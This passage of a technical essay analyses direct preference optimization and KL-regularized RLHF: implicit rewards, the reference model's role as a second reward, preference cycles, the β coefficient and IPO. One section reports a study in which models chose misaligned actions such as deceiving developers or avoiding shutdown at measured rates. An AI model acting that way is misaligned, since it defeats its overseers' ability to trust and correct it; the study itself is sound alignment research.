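Two lemmas show why the choice among equivalent rewards rarely matters. These rewards imply the same preference probabilities, because the added constant cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. They also have the same optimal policy under the KL penalty, because the constant multiplies every exp(r/β) by the same factor, and dividing by Z removes that factor.

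Theorem 1 in the paper shows that every reward function is equivalent to one of the form β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π, provided that β is positive and the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability. The proof finds the optimal policy for the reward and subtracts β log Z from the reward. Because β log Z depends only on the prompt, the result is equivalent to the original reward. By the solved formula, it also equals β times the log-ratio for the optimal policy.

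Each class contains exactly one reward of this form. If two rewards in the same class were both log-ratios times β, their policies would differ by a factor of exp(c/β), where c is the difference between the rewards. Both policies' probabilities sum to one, so c must be zero. In the toy case this reward is (−0.87, 0.13, 2.13), the version for which Z equals 1.

Subtracting β log Z can also reduce noise in reinforcement learning. Adding a constant to the reward does not change the optimal policy, but it can make the gradient estimates noisier. Earlier RLHF work reduced this noise by subtracting the score of a human-written response, which Rafailov and colleagues interpret as a single-sample estimate of β log Z. The implicit reward already has the exact value of β log Z subtracted.

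Because of the missing constant, implicit rewards can rank the responses to one prompt but not responses to different prompts. Suppose that every response to a second prompt has a true reward of 5. The optimal policy for that prompt is the reference model, so every implicit reward is 0. Response C in the toy case has a true reward of only 3 but an implicit reward of 2.13, so it would wrongly rank above every response to the second prompt.

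### What the recovery assumes

Theorem 1 guarantees that a suitable policy exists. Whether training finds it depends on four assumptions: people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the network can represent any distribution over responses, the comparisons cover the responses, and training fully minimises the loss.

DPO's derivation treats the policy as a table with a separate entry for every prompt and response, but a language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove that, with unlimited Bradley–Terry data, DPO finds the reward whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, among the rewards the network can express. Closeness is measured by a KL divergence that weights each pair by its frequency in the data. If the network can express the true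 reward, this divergence is zero and DPO returns both the reward and the RLHF policy. Otherwise, the recovered reward depends on which pairs people compared, and the resulting policy can even earn less reward than the reference model.

Even when the policy is a table of probabilities, the reward DPO recovers depends on which responses people compare. If they compare only A and B in the toy case, the loss fixes the odds of B against A at 0.97 to 1 but does not constrain the probability of C. A policy that gives C its original 5% minimises the loss, and so does one that gives C 98% and leaves about 1% each for A and B. The second policy makes B, the preferred response, 25 times less likely than it was under the reference model. Adding comparisons between B and C would determine all three probabilities, since people need only compare enough pairs to link all the responses in a chain. With real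 text, a prompt may have one labelled pair and an astronomical number of possible answers, so nearly all of the implicit reward comes from how the network generalises.

Requiring full minimisation is strange when labels are few, because the loss on a finite dataset may reach its minimum only at infinite reward gaps. Yang and colleagues prove an equivalence for their own constrained method under looser conditions. The network must come within a fixed error of the target, the trained policy must be close to the best available one on average, and the error in the estimated preference rates must shrink with the inverse square root of the number of labels. That rate applies to repeated labels for the same pair, so a larger dataset with one label per pair would not achieve it.

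### Preferences that no reward can produce

Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, the log-odds of a preference equal the difference between two rewards, so the log-odds around any loop of responses add up to zero. We can check this on the data. In the toy case, the log-odds are 1 for B over A, 2 for C over B and −3 for A over C. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states the converse, that if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop, some reward reproduces them exactly. Two comparisons determine the third, and *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) gives the formula in terms of probabilities. If B beats A 73% of the time and C beats B 88% of the time, C must beat A 95% of the time.

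Suppose that people prefer B to A, C to B and A to C, each 73% of the time. The log-odds around the loop add up to 3, so no reward fits these preferences, including the implicit reward of any policy. If each pair appears equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward. DPO would then leave the reference model unchanged, with a loss of 0.69 on every pair, even though people had a clear favourite in each comparison.

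Such loops can arise even when every labeler is consistent. If three labelers rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory, and *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses it to show that no reward model can capture a group's preferences when they form a cycle. Replacing the logistic function with another curve would not help, because A's reward would still have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's and C's higher than A's, which is impossible.

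Cycles can also arise when different criteria decide different pairs. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes four small datasets of 216 to 363 cases built from UltraFeedback, which rates each response for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. The researchers looked for prompts with at least three responses where, for example, honesty favours A over B, helpfulness favours B over C and honesty favours C over A. They chose the criterion for each pair to create a cycle, so the datasets show that cycles are possible but not how common they are in ordinary labelling.

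Preferences can violate the model even when they contain no cycle. If B beats A with log-odds of 1, C beats B with log-odds of 2, and C beats A with log-odds of 1, then the ordering C, B, A is consistent, but the reward gap between C and A would have to be both 3 and 1. DPO would return a compromise between the two. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) splits such data into a linear part, which a reward can produce, and a cyclic part, which it cannot.

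A recovered reward can pass the loop test and still be a poor one. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* considers labelers who systematically prefer familiar formats or concise answers. That preference can fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, so DPO would recover it as reward. The recovered reward would then rank two answers opposite to the labelers' considered judgement wherever the preference outweighs the quality difference they noticed.

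### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO with models of up to 6 billion parameters on three tasks. In the first, GPT-2-large continued the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. Across 22 training runs with several methods, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO could use the true reward. For summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written summary about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. For news articles, which neither model had trained on, the win rates against the reference summaries fell to 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

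The evidence from dialogue was weaker. DPO did about as well as sampling 128 responses and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. The researchers used this method as a rough stand-in for PPO because they found no prompt or sampling temperature at which a publicly available PPO model beat Pythia-2.8B, the pretrained model from which they had built their DPO policy. All three tasks measured the quality of the policies, not the accuracy of the implicit reward. The results established DPO as a competitive training method that takes little compute. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) classifies its successors by the part of the method they change, such as the data or the constraint. Some of them, including SimPO, remove the reference model from the loss, and for a model trained that way the derivation no longer identifies β times the log-ratio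 as the reward.

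## What does the reference model add to what is optimised?

Some successors to DPO drop the reference model from the loss. We can see what this changes by splitting the KL penalty into two parts and examining the reference model's part separately.

### The reference model as a second reward

The log of a ratio is a difference of logs, so the penalty separates:

−β · KL(π, π_ref) = β · E[log π_ref(y|x)] − β · E[log π(y|x)]

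Both averages run over responses from the policy. The last term, with its minus sign, is β times the policy's entropy H(π). The objective becomes

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) + β log π_ref(y|x) ] + β · H(π)

The expression in square brackets is the total score of a response. The reference model's log-probability enters it in the same way as the reward, and each nat is worth β units of reward. The entropy term depends only on how evenly the policy spreads its probability, so any tendency to favour one response over another comes from the total score. The optimal policy is proportional to exp(total score/β). For the toy case with β = 1:

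| Response | Reward | log π_ref | Total score | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.36 | −0.36 | 0.29 |
| B | 1 | −1.39 | −0.39 | 0.29 |
| C | 3 | −3.00 | 0.00 | 0.42 |

C's reward is 3 higher than A's, but its total score is only 0.36 higher. B has a higher reward than A but a slightly lower total score, so the optimal policy produces B slightly less often than A.

The reference model makes A 14 times as likely as C, so C's lead over A in total score is 3 − β ln 14. The lead disappears at β = 3/ln 14, or about 1.14. Above that value, A is the most probable response under the optimal policy, even though it has the lowest reward of the three. B is never the most probable response at any β.

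The less likely a response is under the reference model, the more reward it needs to become probable. A response with a reference probability of one in a million needs a reward about 13.5β higher than A's to become as probable as A. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, no finite reward can make a response possible if its reference probability is zero. Language models give every token some probability, so exact zeros are rare. However, reinforcement learning starts by sampling from a copy of the reference model, so a one-in-a-million response would appear about once in a million samples.

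The total score ranks individual strings of text, but one answer often has many wordings, so the most probable response may not show what the policy usually says. Suppose C has two equally good wordings, each with a reference probability of 0.025 and a reward of 3. Each wording now has a total score of −0.69, which is lower than A's, so A is the most probable single response. But the policy gives C in one wording or the other 42% of the time, and A only 29% of the time.

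### Scoring with and without the reference model

DPO's derivation recovers the reward by subtracting the reference model's log-probability from the policy's. Without that subtraction, β log π* gives the total score, up to a constant for each prompt. In the toy case, the log-ratio gives the true gap of 3 between C and A, while the policy alone puts C only 0.36 ahead of A and B 0.03 behind A.

The difference is large in trained models too. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models with DPO and checked how often each score ranked the better of two held-out responses higher. With β = 0.1, the log-ratio did so for 72% of pairs with one model and 77% with the other. The policy's probability alone did so for 50% and 46%, no better than guessing. Both reference models slightly favoured the worse response,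 ranking the better one higher for only 44% of pairs. With β = 0.01, where the reference model counts for less in the total score, the policy alone ranked the better response higher for 61% of pairs.

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, made the same comparison for 14 public DPO models. Their benchmark consists of prompts with one better and one worse response, and a model scores a point when it ranks the better one higher, so guessing earns 50%. All 14 models did worse without the reference, by between 4.5 and 18 points. Five of them show the pattern:

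| Model | Average with reference | Average without | Change on chat | Change on safety | Change on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 82.2 | 64.2 | −6.4 | −35.3 | −1.6 |
| Tülu 2 DPO 13B | 78.8 | 62.9 | −10.3 | −36.5 | +2.2 |
| Nous Hermes 2 Mistral 7B | 78.0 | 62.5 | −6.1 | −48.7 | +13.7 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 71.3 | 66.8 | +35.8 | −27.9 | +3.9 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 69.7 | 60.0 | −6.1 | −25.3 | +6.1 |

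Without the reference model, performance dropped most on safety questions, where the better response is often a refusal. On reasoning, most models improved slightly. Much of the reasoning set pairs correct code with a buggy version that differs by a token or two. The reference model probably already gives the correct code a higher probability, so subtracting its score would remove useful information.

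The Qwen models' accuracy on ordinary chat rose by 25 to 36 points when Lambert and colleagues removed the reference model. The reference may have been the wrong one. Qwen's documentation says that the models were trained with DPO but does not name the reference model, and the 7B model scored about 54% on chat with the reference, barely above chance. When Lambert and colleagues deliberately used a similar but different base model as the reference, accuracy fell to roughly chance. A log-ratio with the wrong reference can therefore be less accurate than using no reference at all.

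*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) seems to contradict RewardBench. It trained implicit reward models to judge the steps of a solution, with and without a reference model, and found that leaving the reference out of both training and scoring did not reduce performance. The reference model generally gives different responses different probabilities, so log π_ref is not a constant that cancels when one ranks responses, as the paper claims. The network probably learned to represent the reward in its own log-probabilities, since training never used a reference. RewardBench removed the reference only when scoring models that had been trained with one, so its scores were total scores.

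Lambert and colleagues suggest scoring responses by the policy's own probability when the reference model is unavailable. The formula doesn't justify comparing these scores with log-ratios. Even when the reference model is available, the log-ratio can perform poorly as a reward. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, using a Tülu 3 model's log-ratio as the reward gave an average score of 55.4, compared with 70.0 for one explicit reward model.

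### Choosing a different reference

Liu and colleagues separated the two roles that the supervised model usually plays, starting point and reference. They started DPO from one model and penalised its distance from another, stronger one, using about 64,000 preference pairs labelled by GPT-4. They measured the results with AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares each answer with one that GPT-4 wrote, and they adjusted the scores for length. The best scores across several values of β were:

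| Starting model | Before DPO | Itself as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as reference | Llama-3-70B-Instruct as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, supervised | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tülu 2 7B | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

The two stronger models score 20.55 and 34.40 by themselves. A stronger reference helped only in some pairings. Llama 3 is a much better model than Mistral, but it was a worse reference for Mistral than the starting Mistral model was. With the Mistral reference, Tülu scored lower after training than before, and its output degenerated at small values of β.

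Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference has to resemble the model in training. The two Mistral models share a base, whereas Tülu 2 comes from Llama 2. Liu and colleagues have no measure of similarity to test this, because estimates of the KL divergence between such models are too noisy. The Tülu and Llama 3 pairing worked even though the two models split text into different tokens. The evidence comes from two 7-billion-parameter models and an automatic judge, so it is more useful as a warning against assuming that a stronger reference helps than as a rule for choosing one.

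With itself as the reference, Mistral did best at β = 0.01. With the stronger Mistral as the reference, it did best at β = 1 and still scored 18.74 at β = 10. At β = 10, a reward gap of 3 between two responses multiplies the reference model's odds by only 1.35, so training mostly copies the reference's odds on the pairs. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from the reference, as one would expect if its log-probability acts as a second reward. The best score, 20.25, was just below the reference model's own.

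Liu and colleagues also tried a reference that gives each response the probability that the model would write it without the prompt, so the log-ratio measures how much more likely the prompt makes the response. This reached 13.63, lower than ordinary DPO.

### Updating or dropping the reference

Liu and colleagues cite Gorbatovski and colleagues, who found that updating the reference during training improves DPO. Suppose training reaches the optimum with β = 2, and the tuned policy then becomes the reference for a second round with the same reward and β. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/2), so two rounds multiply them by exp(r), the same as one round with β = 1. In the toy case, the probability of C rises from 0.05 to 0.17 and then to 0.42. More rounds push it towards 1, because each round's KL penalty is measured from the latest reference.

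Updating the reference model also changes which log-ratio recovers the reward. Multiplying the log-ratio between the final policy and the latest reference by β = 2 gives the correct reward gap of 3 between C and A. Using the original reference instead gives a gap of 6.

Liu and colleagues show that replacing β times the log-ratio with β log π in the DPO loss, which removes the reference, corresponds to maximising the reward plus β times the entropy. This is the same as using a reference that gives every response equal probability. In the toy case with β = 1, C would then have a probability of 0.84 instead of 0.42, which looks like an improvement only because all three responses are sensible. For real text, such a reference would give equal probability to every possible string of tokens, almost all of them gibberish, and a reward model would have to give the gibberish low scores.

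In the experiment with the supervised Mistral model, removing the reference brought the policy's probabilities closer to the preferences but made its writing worse. The probabilities of the version without a reference ranked held-out pairs correctly 70% of the time, against 61% for DPO's, but that version scored 12.84, against 16.25 for DPO. Its average output length was 745, against 359 for DPO and 205 before training. It also needed a β of 100.

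Methods without a reference usually add some other restraint. ORPO adds ordinary supervised training on the preferred responses. *SimPO* (2024) uses the average log-probability per token instead of the sum, because a sum penalises long responses and training would have to inflate their probabilities to compensate. SimPO drops the reference to save memory and to stop the ranking by reward from disagreeing with the ranking by probability, as it did for A and B in the toy case.

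That disagreement comes from using a reference model, and whether it is a problem depends on what the reference is for. Liu and colleagues report that ORPO, which has no reference model, scored 14.7 in a comparable setting. A published DPO model trained with β = 0.1 scored lower, at 13.42, but DPO with a tuned β scored higher than ORPO. Part of the apparent advantage of dropping the reference therefore came from comparing it with badly tuned DPO.

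### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) object to the reference model for a different reason in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They argue that when people disagree, a model should reproduce the share of people who hold each preference. For example, a restaurant chain that wants to add a dish needs to know whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. A policy is preference matching if its probabilities equal the shares that the reward model implies, which means that π(y|x) is proportional to exp(r).

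The KL penalty prevents this. With β = 1, the tuned policy's odds between two responses are the reference model's odds multiplied by the odds implied by the reward. Suppose that 60% of people prefer the first response and the reference model's odds are 99 to 1 in its favour. The tuned policy then gives the second response only 0.7% of the probability that the two share, although 40% of people prefer it. If the reference model's odds are instead 99 to 1 in favour of the second response, the first gets only 1.5%, although most people prefer it. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. It happens even if the reward model is perfect, and replacing the KL divergence with another measure from the same family (the f-divergences) does not remove it.

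Xiao and colleagues found that such skew is common. When they sampled two responses to a prompt from Llama-2-7B, one response very often had nearly all of their combined probability. The reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is one cause, because every extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below one.

Xiao and colleagues prove that preference matching requires replacing the KL penalty with the policy's entropy, weighted by exactly 1, apart from terms that do not affect the optimum. When they tried this on text, a small model, OPT-1.3B, reached a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model has at each token, so the output was close to random.

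Their fix trains with the entropy term where the reference model's probability is above a threshold, and with the KL penalty where it is below. The divergence between the trained model's preferences over pairs and the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, improvements of 29% and 41%. But for Llama, perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64 and responses more than doubled in length, from 108 to 254.

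The algebra is correct, but comparing the probabilities of two particular strings exaggerates the problem, because an opinion can be worded in many ways. A response recommending tea could have a very different probability from one recommending coffee because one is longer, even if the model recommends each drink half the time. To show that minority views disappear, one would have to add up the probabilities of all the responses that express each view. Xiao and colleagues also limit their aim to questions without a single correct answer. For a factual question, a policy that gives the wrong answer as often as people prefer it would be bad.

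### The same fine-tuning after different pretraining

If the reference model acts as a second reward, identical fine-tuning should produce different behaviour in models with different pretraining. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four models of 6.9 billion parameters. One was pretrained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were pretrained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other. All four then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and the same DPO on 270,000 preference pairs.

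Each test scenario offered one acceptable action and one misaligned action, such as deceiving developers or avoiding shutdown. Before fine-tuning, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, the filtered model 31%, the model with the bad examples 51% and the model with the good examples 9%. After fine-tuning, with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model chose it 34% of the time and the model with the good examples 9%.

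More precisely, the formula predicts that fine-tuning with the same reward and the same β multiplies the odds of the misaligned action by the same factor in every model, so the ratio between two models' odds should not change. Before fine-tuning, the ordinary model's odds were about eight times those of the model with the good examples, and afterwards they were about five times. This comparison is only a rough check, because the figures average over thousands of questions, the prompts differed before and after, and the supervised stage had no KL penalty.

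The model pretrained with the bad examples does not fit the prediction. It started with the most misaligned choices and finished with fewer than the ordinary model, and a fixed reward cannot reverse an order in this way. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier for later training to target, which would mean that the models learned different things from the same preference data. The effects of pretraining can outlast fine-tuning, as they did with the good examples, but the starting probabilities alone are not enough to predict the result.

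Pretraining can also affect the reward itself, because developers usually build an explicit reward model from a language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement and freedom, and the Gemma-based models to words about love and friendship. The difference appeared again when the researchers trained their own reward models on the same data with the same settings, and it was hard to remove with more data.

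Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the underlying language models. They treated the log-ratio of a Llama model to a Gemma model as an implicit reward. The raw ratio gave extreme values to junk tokens that neither model would produce, so they weighted it by the average of the two probabilities. "Freedom" then ranked first and "Love" second from last, above only a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama and a Gemma model. Switching the reference from Gemma to Llama while keeping the reward fixed adds β times the unweighted log-ratio to the total score, so the choice of reference affects which values score highly.

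### Belief or preference?

We cannot tell from the tuned policy alone whether the reference model represents a belief or a preference. Suppose the reference gives A, B and C equal probability, their rewards are −0.36, −0.39 and 0.00, and β = 1. The optimal policy is then the same as in the original toy case. Someone who sees only the tuned policy can recover the total score, but not how much of it came from the reward.

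The belief reading fits the origin of log π_ref better than the preference reading does. Pretraining fits a model to predict text, so log π_ref measures how expected a response is. Its probabilities also behave like beliefs. When C had two wordings, each had half the reference probability, and the total probability of C stayed the same. A preference would not split this way, because people don't like an answer less when they learn it can be phrased differently. The reasoning results in RewardBench suggest that the reference model's expectations sometimes contain information about quality as well.

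However, the reference term does not lose influence as evidence accumulates, as a belief about which response is best should. In the toy case, the reward is known exactly and C is certainly the best response, but the optimal policy at β = 1 still gives A 29% of the time. Collecting ten times as many comparisons would make a reward model more accurate but would not change the weight on the reference. The term makes sense as a belief about what people would write, but not about what they would like.

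The reference model's log-probability acts as a preference in the objective, traded against reward at a fixed rate. Ziegler and colleagues used it to keep text coherent and on topic, and a reference that imitates humans can also serve as a safety constraint. KL-regularized RLHF therefore uses a prediction about text as a preference for predictable text. This is harmless when predictable text is also good, as with grammar or correct code, but it does damage when text is improbable for reasons unrelated to its quality, as with a response that is unlikely only because it is long, or a minority opinion that rarely appears in the training data.

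Xiao and colleagues' fix uses the reference model to decide whether a string is plausible language, where its prediction is useful evidence, but ignores how it ranks the plausible responses. With the ordinary KL penalty, that ranking is part of the goal, and β sets how much it counts.

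## What does the coefficient β change?

The reward enters the posterior formula only as r/β, so multiplying every reward and β by the same number leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In the toy case, rewards of 0, 10 and 30 with β = 10 give the same probabilities as rewards of 0, 1 and 3 with β = 1. The inversion therefore requires the β used in training, because without it one can find only the ratios between the reward gaps.

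### The curve of reward against KL

As β grows, exp(r/β) approaches 1 for every response and the optimal policy approaches the reference model. As β shrinks towards zero, the policy concentrates on the responses with the highest reward. If several responses tie, they keep their relative probabilities from the reference model.

Each β between these limits gives one optimal policy, with an expected reward R and a KL divergence K from the reference model. Together these policies trace a curve, and β is its slope. To see why, write t for 1/β. The optimal score, β log Z, equals R − βK, so

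K = t · R − log Z

The derivative of log Z with respect to t is R, the average reward under the optimal policy. A small change in t therefore changes K by R · dt + t · dR − R · dt = t · dR, so dR/dK = 1/t = β. In the toy case, lowering β from 1.1 to 0.9 raises the expected reward by 0.337 and the KL divergence by 0.341, a slope of 0.99.

β is thus the reward that the last nat of divergence brings in. Earlier nats bring in more. At β = 1 the optimal policy gains 1.15 in reward over the reference model for 0.68 nats, an average of 1.7 per nat.

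Some developers choose a target KL divergence instead of a fixed β. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, recommends starting PPO with a coefficient of 0.01 to 0.1 and letting a controller adjust it until the divergence settles at 4 to 8 nats. Recovering the implied reward then requires the final β, because the starting value would give the wrong scale.

### The square-root relation

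For small shifts the curve has a simple shape. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the reward under the reference model. (This σ is a number, not the logistic function σ(·).) When β is large compared with the spread of rewards, log Z is approximately μ/β + σ²/(2β²), which gives

R − μ ≈ σ²/β and K ≈ σ²/(2β²)

Eliminating β leaves

R − μ ≈ σ · √(2K)

Under this relation, doubling the gain in reward takes four times the divergence. The toy case has μ = 0.40 and σ = 0.73, and the approximation fares as follows:

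| β | KL in nats | Actual gain in reward | σ√(2K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.059 | 0.057 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 1.15 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 2.37 | 2.34 | 1.60 |

The approximation is too low at larger shifts because the best response is rare. As the policy moves towards C, its rewards become more varied than the reference model's, which makes the average reward easier to raise. The gain eventually levels off because no policy can average more than 3. If the rewards followed a normal distribution under the reference model, the relation would be exact at every β.

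Bai and colleagues at Anthropic observed nearly this pattern in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). During much of their RLHF training, reward rose almost linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Their explanation is that a small change in a policy alters the reward in proportion to the size of the change, and the KL divergence in proportion to the square of that size.

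That explanation doesn't require the policy to be optimal, so a straight line is weak evidence that training followed the optimal curve. In the toy case, moving a little probability from A to B and leaving C unchanged also gives a straight line, but the gain is 0.43 · √(2K), compared with 0.73 · √(2K) on the optimal curve. A stronger test would compare the measured slope with the reward's standard deviation under the reference model.

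It is also odd that the relation holds when the divergence reaches tens of nats, which is not a small shift for a whole response. The length of the response may explain this, since twenty nats spread over 200 tokens is only 0.1 nats per token. If the reward were a sum of independent contributions from each token, the gains and the divergences would both add up across tokens, and the square-root relation would hold as long as the shift at each token stayed small. Real rewards are not sums of this kind, so this is at most part of the explanation.

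### What a preference costs in DPO

In DPO, β also converts label frequencies into changes of probability. Let h be the log-ratio gap, meaning the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the other. The loss that Rafailov and colleagues derived fits the labels with

P(preferred) = σ(β · h)

If 75% of people prefer one response, the fit is exact when the gap h equals ln 3/β. At β = 0.5 the gap is 2.2 nats, and the tuned policy's odds for the preferred response are 9 times the reference model's. At β = 0.1, a common default, the gap is 11 nats and the odds are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, times the reference model's. If the reference model gave the two responses equal probability, the policy would choose the preferred one 90% of the time at β = 0.5 and 99.998% of the time at β = 0.1, and would match the 75% only at β = 1.

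The labels are the same in each case, and so is the implicit reward gap, ln 3. In DPO the Bradley–Terry model fixes the units of reward, so with enough labels and training, changing β affects how far the policy moves from the reference model but not the implicit reward.

In an example from Roitman, training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer from −16.1 to −15.3 and lowered that of the rejected answer from −12.5 to −12.8. The two changes add up to 1.1 nats, so the odds of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one have tripled. At β = 0.1, the predicted preference is still only 52.7%, so training continues to raise the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. At β = 1, the predicted preference would be 75%.

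A very small β therefore turns mild preferences into extreme probabilities. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization: Datasets, Theories, Variants, and Applications*, by Xiao, Wang and colleagues, covers work up to September 2025 and reports that lowering β generally improves performance up to a point. Below that point, the model assigns drastically different probabilities to a small set of tokens and its output breaks down.

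### Label noise

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that labelers are equally noisy on every prompt. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, drop this assumption. In their model, a person's impression of a response is its reward plus random noise multiplied by a scale q that depends on the prompt. The chance of preferring the first of two responses becomes

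P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) / q(x) )

A vague prompt might have a large q, because people would interpret it differently. With a reward gap of 2, people choose the better response 88% of the time if q = 1 and 73% of the time if q = 2. Binary labels determine only the reward gap divided by q, because doubling both the gap and q leaves every probability unchanged.

Ordinary DPO sets q to 1 everywhere, so its log-ratio gap is (reward gap)/(q · β). This is the policy RLHF would produce from the true reward with a coefficient of q · β. Noisier labels therefore act like a larger β on the prompts where they occur, and the recovered reward shrinks by a factor of q there. The recovered reward gaps for two prompts may differ because people valued the responses differently or because they judged one prompt less consistently.

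### Unanimous labels and IPO

If all the labels for a pair agree, as they must when there is only one, DPO pushes the gap h towards infinity at any positive β. The size of the gap when training stops then depends on the number of steps, the learning rate and how much the pairs constrain one another through the network's shared weights.

Azar and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, introduced identity preference optimization (IPO), whose fixed margin comes from replacing the logistic loss with a squared one:

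(β · h − 1/2)²

For a unanimous pair, the loss is lowest at h = 1/(2β), so β limits how far the policy moves even when the data contain no disagreement. At β = 0.1, this gives h = 5 nats, which multiplies the odds by 148. For a pair with mixed labels, the average loss is lowest at h = (p − 1/2)/β, where p is the share of people who chose the preferred response. At β = 0.1, a 75% preference gives h = 2.5, which multiplies the odds by 12, compared with 59,049 under DPO.

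IPO also changes what the inversion returns. Suppose people compare all three pairs in the toy case equally often. They prefer B to A 73% of the time, C to B 88% and C to A 95%, so IPO's targets for β · h are 0.23, 0.38 and 0.45. The first two should add up to the third but don't, so minimizing the loss gives a compromise. B ends up 0.18 above A and C 0.33 above B, whereas the original reward gaps were 1 and 2. The recovered values equal each response's chance of winning against one drawn at random from the three, up to a constant. So β times the log-ratio of an IPO model estimates a win rate, not a Bradley–Terry reward.

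Other losses treat unanimous pairs differently. Roitman describes SLiC-HF, whose loss falls to zero once β · h reaches a chosen threshold, so it stops increasing h at a finite value. He also describes robust DPO, which assumes that a known fraction of labels are flipped and subtracts their expected effect. That correction can make the problem worse, because it subtracts a multiple of the loss for the reversed label. The reversed-label loss grows without limit as h grows, so on a unanimous pair the corrected loss falls towards minus infinity.

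### Conflicting advice about β

At the optimum, a larger β always keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Practical guides are less consistent. In one passage, Roitman writes that a large β requires a large margin and moves the policy aggressively, while a small β keeps it close to the reference. In his table of recommended values, he reverses this order, labeling 0.01 "very aggressive" and 0.5 "very conservative" and suitable for safety fine-tuning that must not damage a model's capabilities.

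The table describes the optimum correctly, but the other passage mixes up two margins. For a given preference, the reward margin β · h is the same at every β, so the log-ratio gap h is smaller when β is larger. Roitman also writes that the margin stabilises around 1/(2β), but that is the target for unanimous pairs in IPO, not DPO.

There is still a real effect in the direction of the first passage, because β multiplies the gradient. Zhao calls attention to these two roles of β, as the coefficient on the KL penalty and as the scale of the margin inside the logistic function. Suppose that plain gradient descent acts directly on the gap h for a pair with a 75% preference. Each step then raises h by

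learning rate × β × (0.75 − σ(β · h))

The first steps are proportional to β, but the final gap is proportional to 1/β. The table below gives h for two values of β, measuring the amount of training as the learning rate times the number of steps:

| Amount of training | h at β = 0.5 | h at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 2.18 | 2.21 |
| 1,000 | 2.20 | 9.59 |
| Unlimited | 2.20 | 10.99 |

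After a short run, the policy with the larger β has moved nearly four times as far as the other, but after a long run it has moved only a fifth as far. With this kind of training, the time needed to get a given fraction of the way to the optimum scales as 1/β², so β = 0.1 takes 25 times as long as β = 0.5. A developer who compares the two policies after a short run could reasonably conclude that a larger β moves the policy more.

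This effect is weaker in practice because developers usually train language models with Adam or a variant of it, which divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. A constant factor of β mostly cancels in that division. Roitman warns that a very small β lets the model move but gives it almost no signal about where to go. That is a fair description of plain gradient descent, but it probably overstates the problem with Adam.

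The reward recovered by the inversion depends on the number of training steps as well as the formula. In the β = 0.1 column, the implicit reward gap β · h is 0.22 after 100 units of training and 0.96 after 1,000, while the true gap is 1.10. If training stops early, the implicit reward is too small, and the smaller β is, the more training it takes to get close to the true value.

### Repeated rounds

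Two rounds at β = 2, with the first round's policy as the second round's reference, gave the same result as one round at β = 1. In general, K such rounds with the same reward and the same β give

π_K(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(K · r(x, y)/β)

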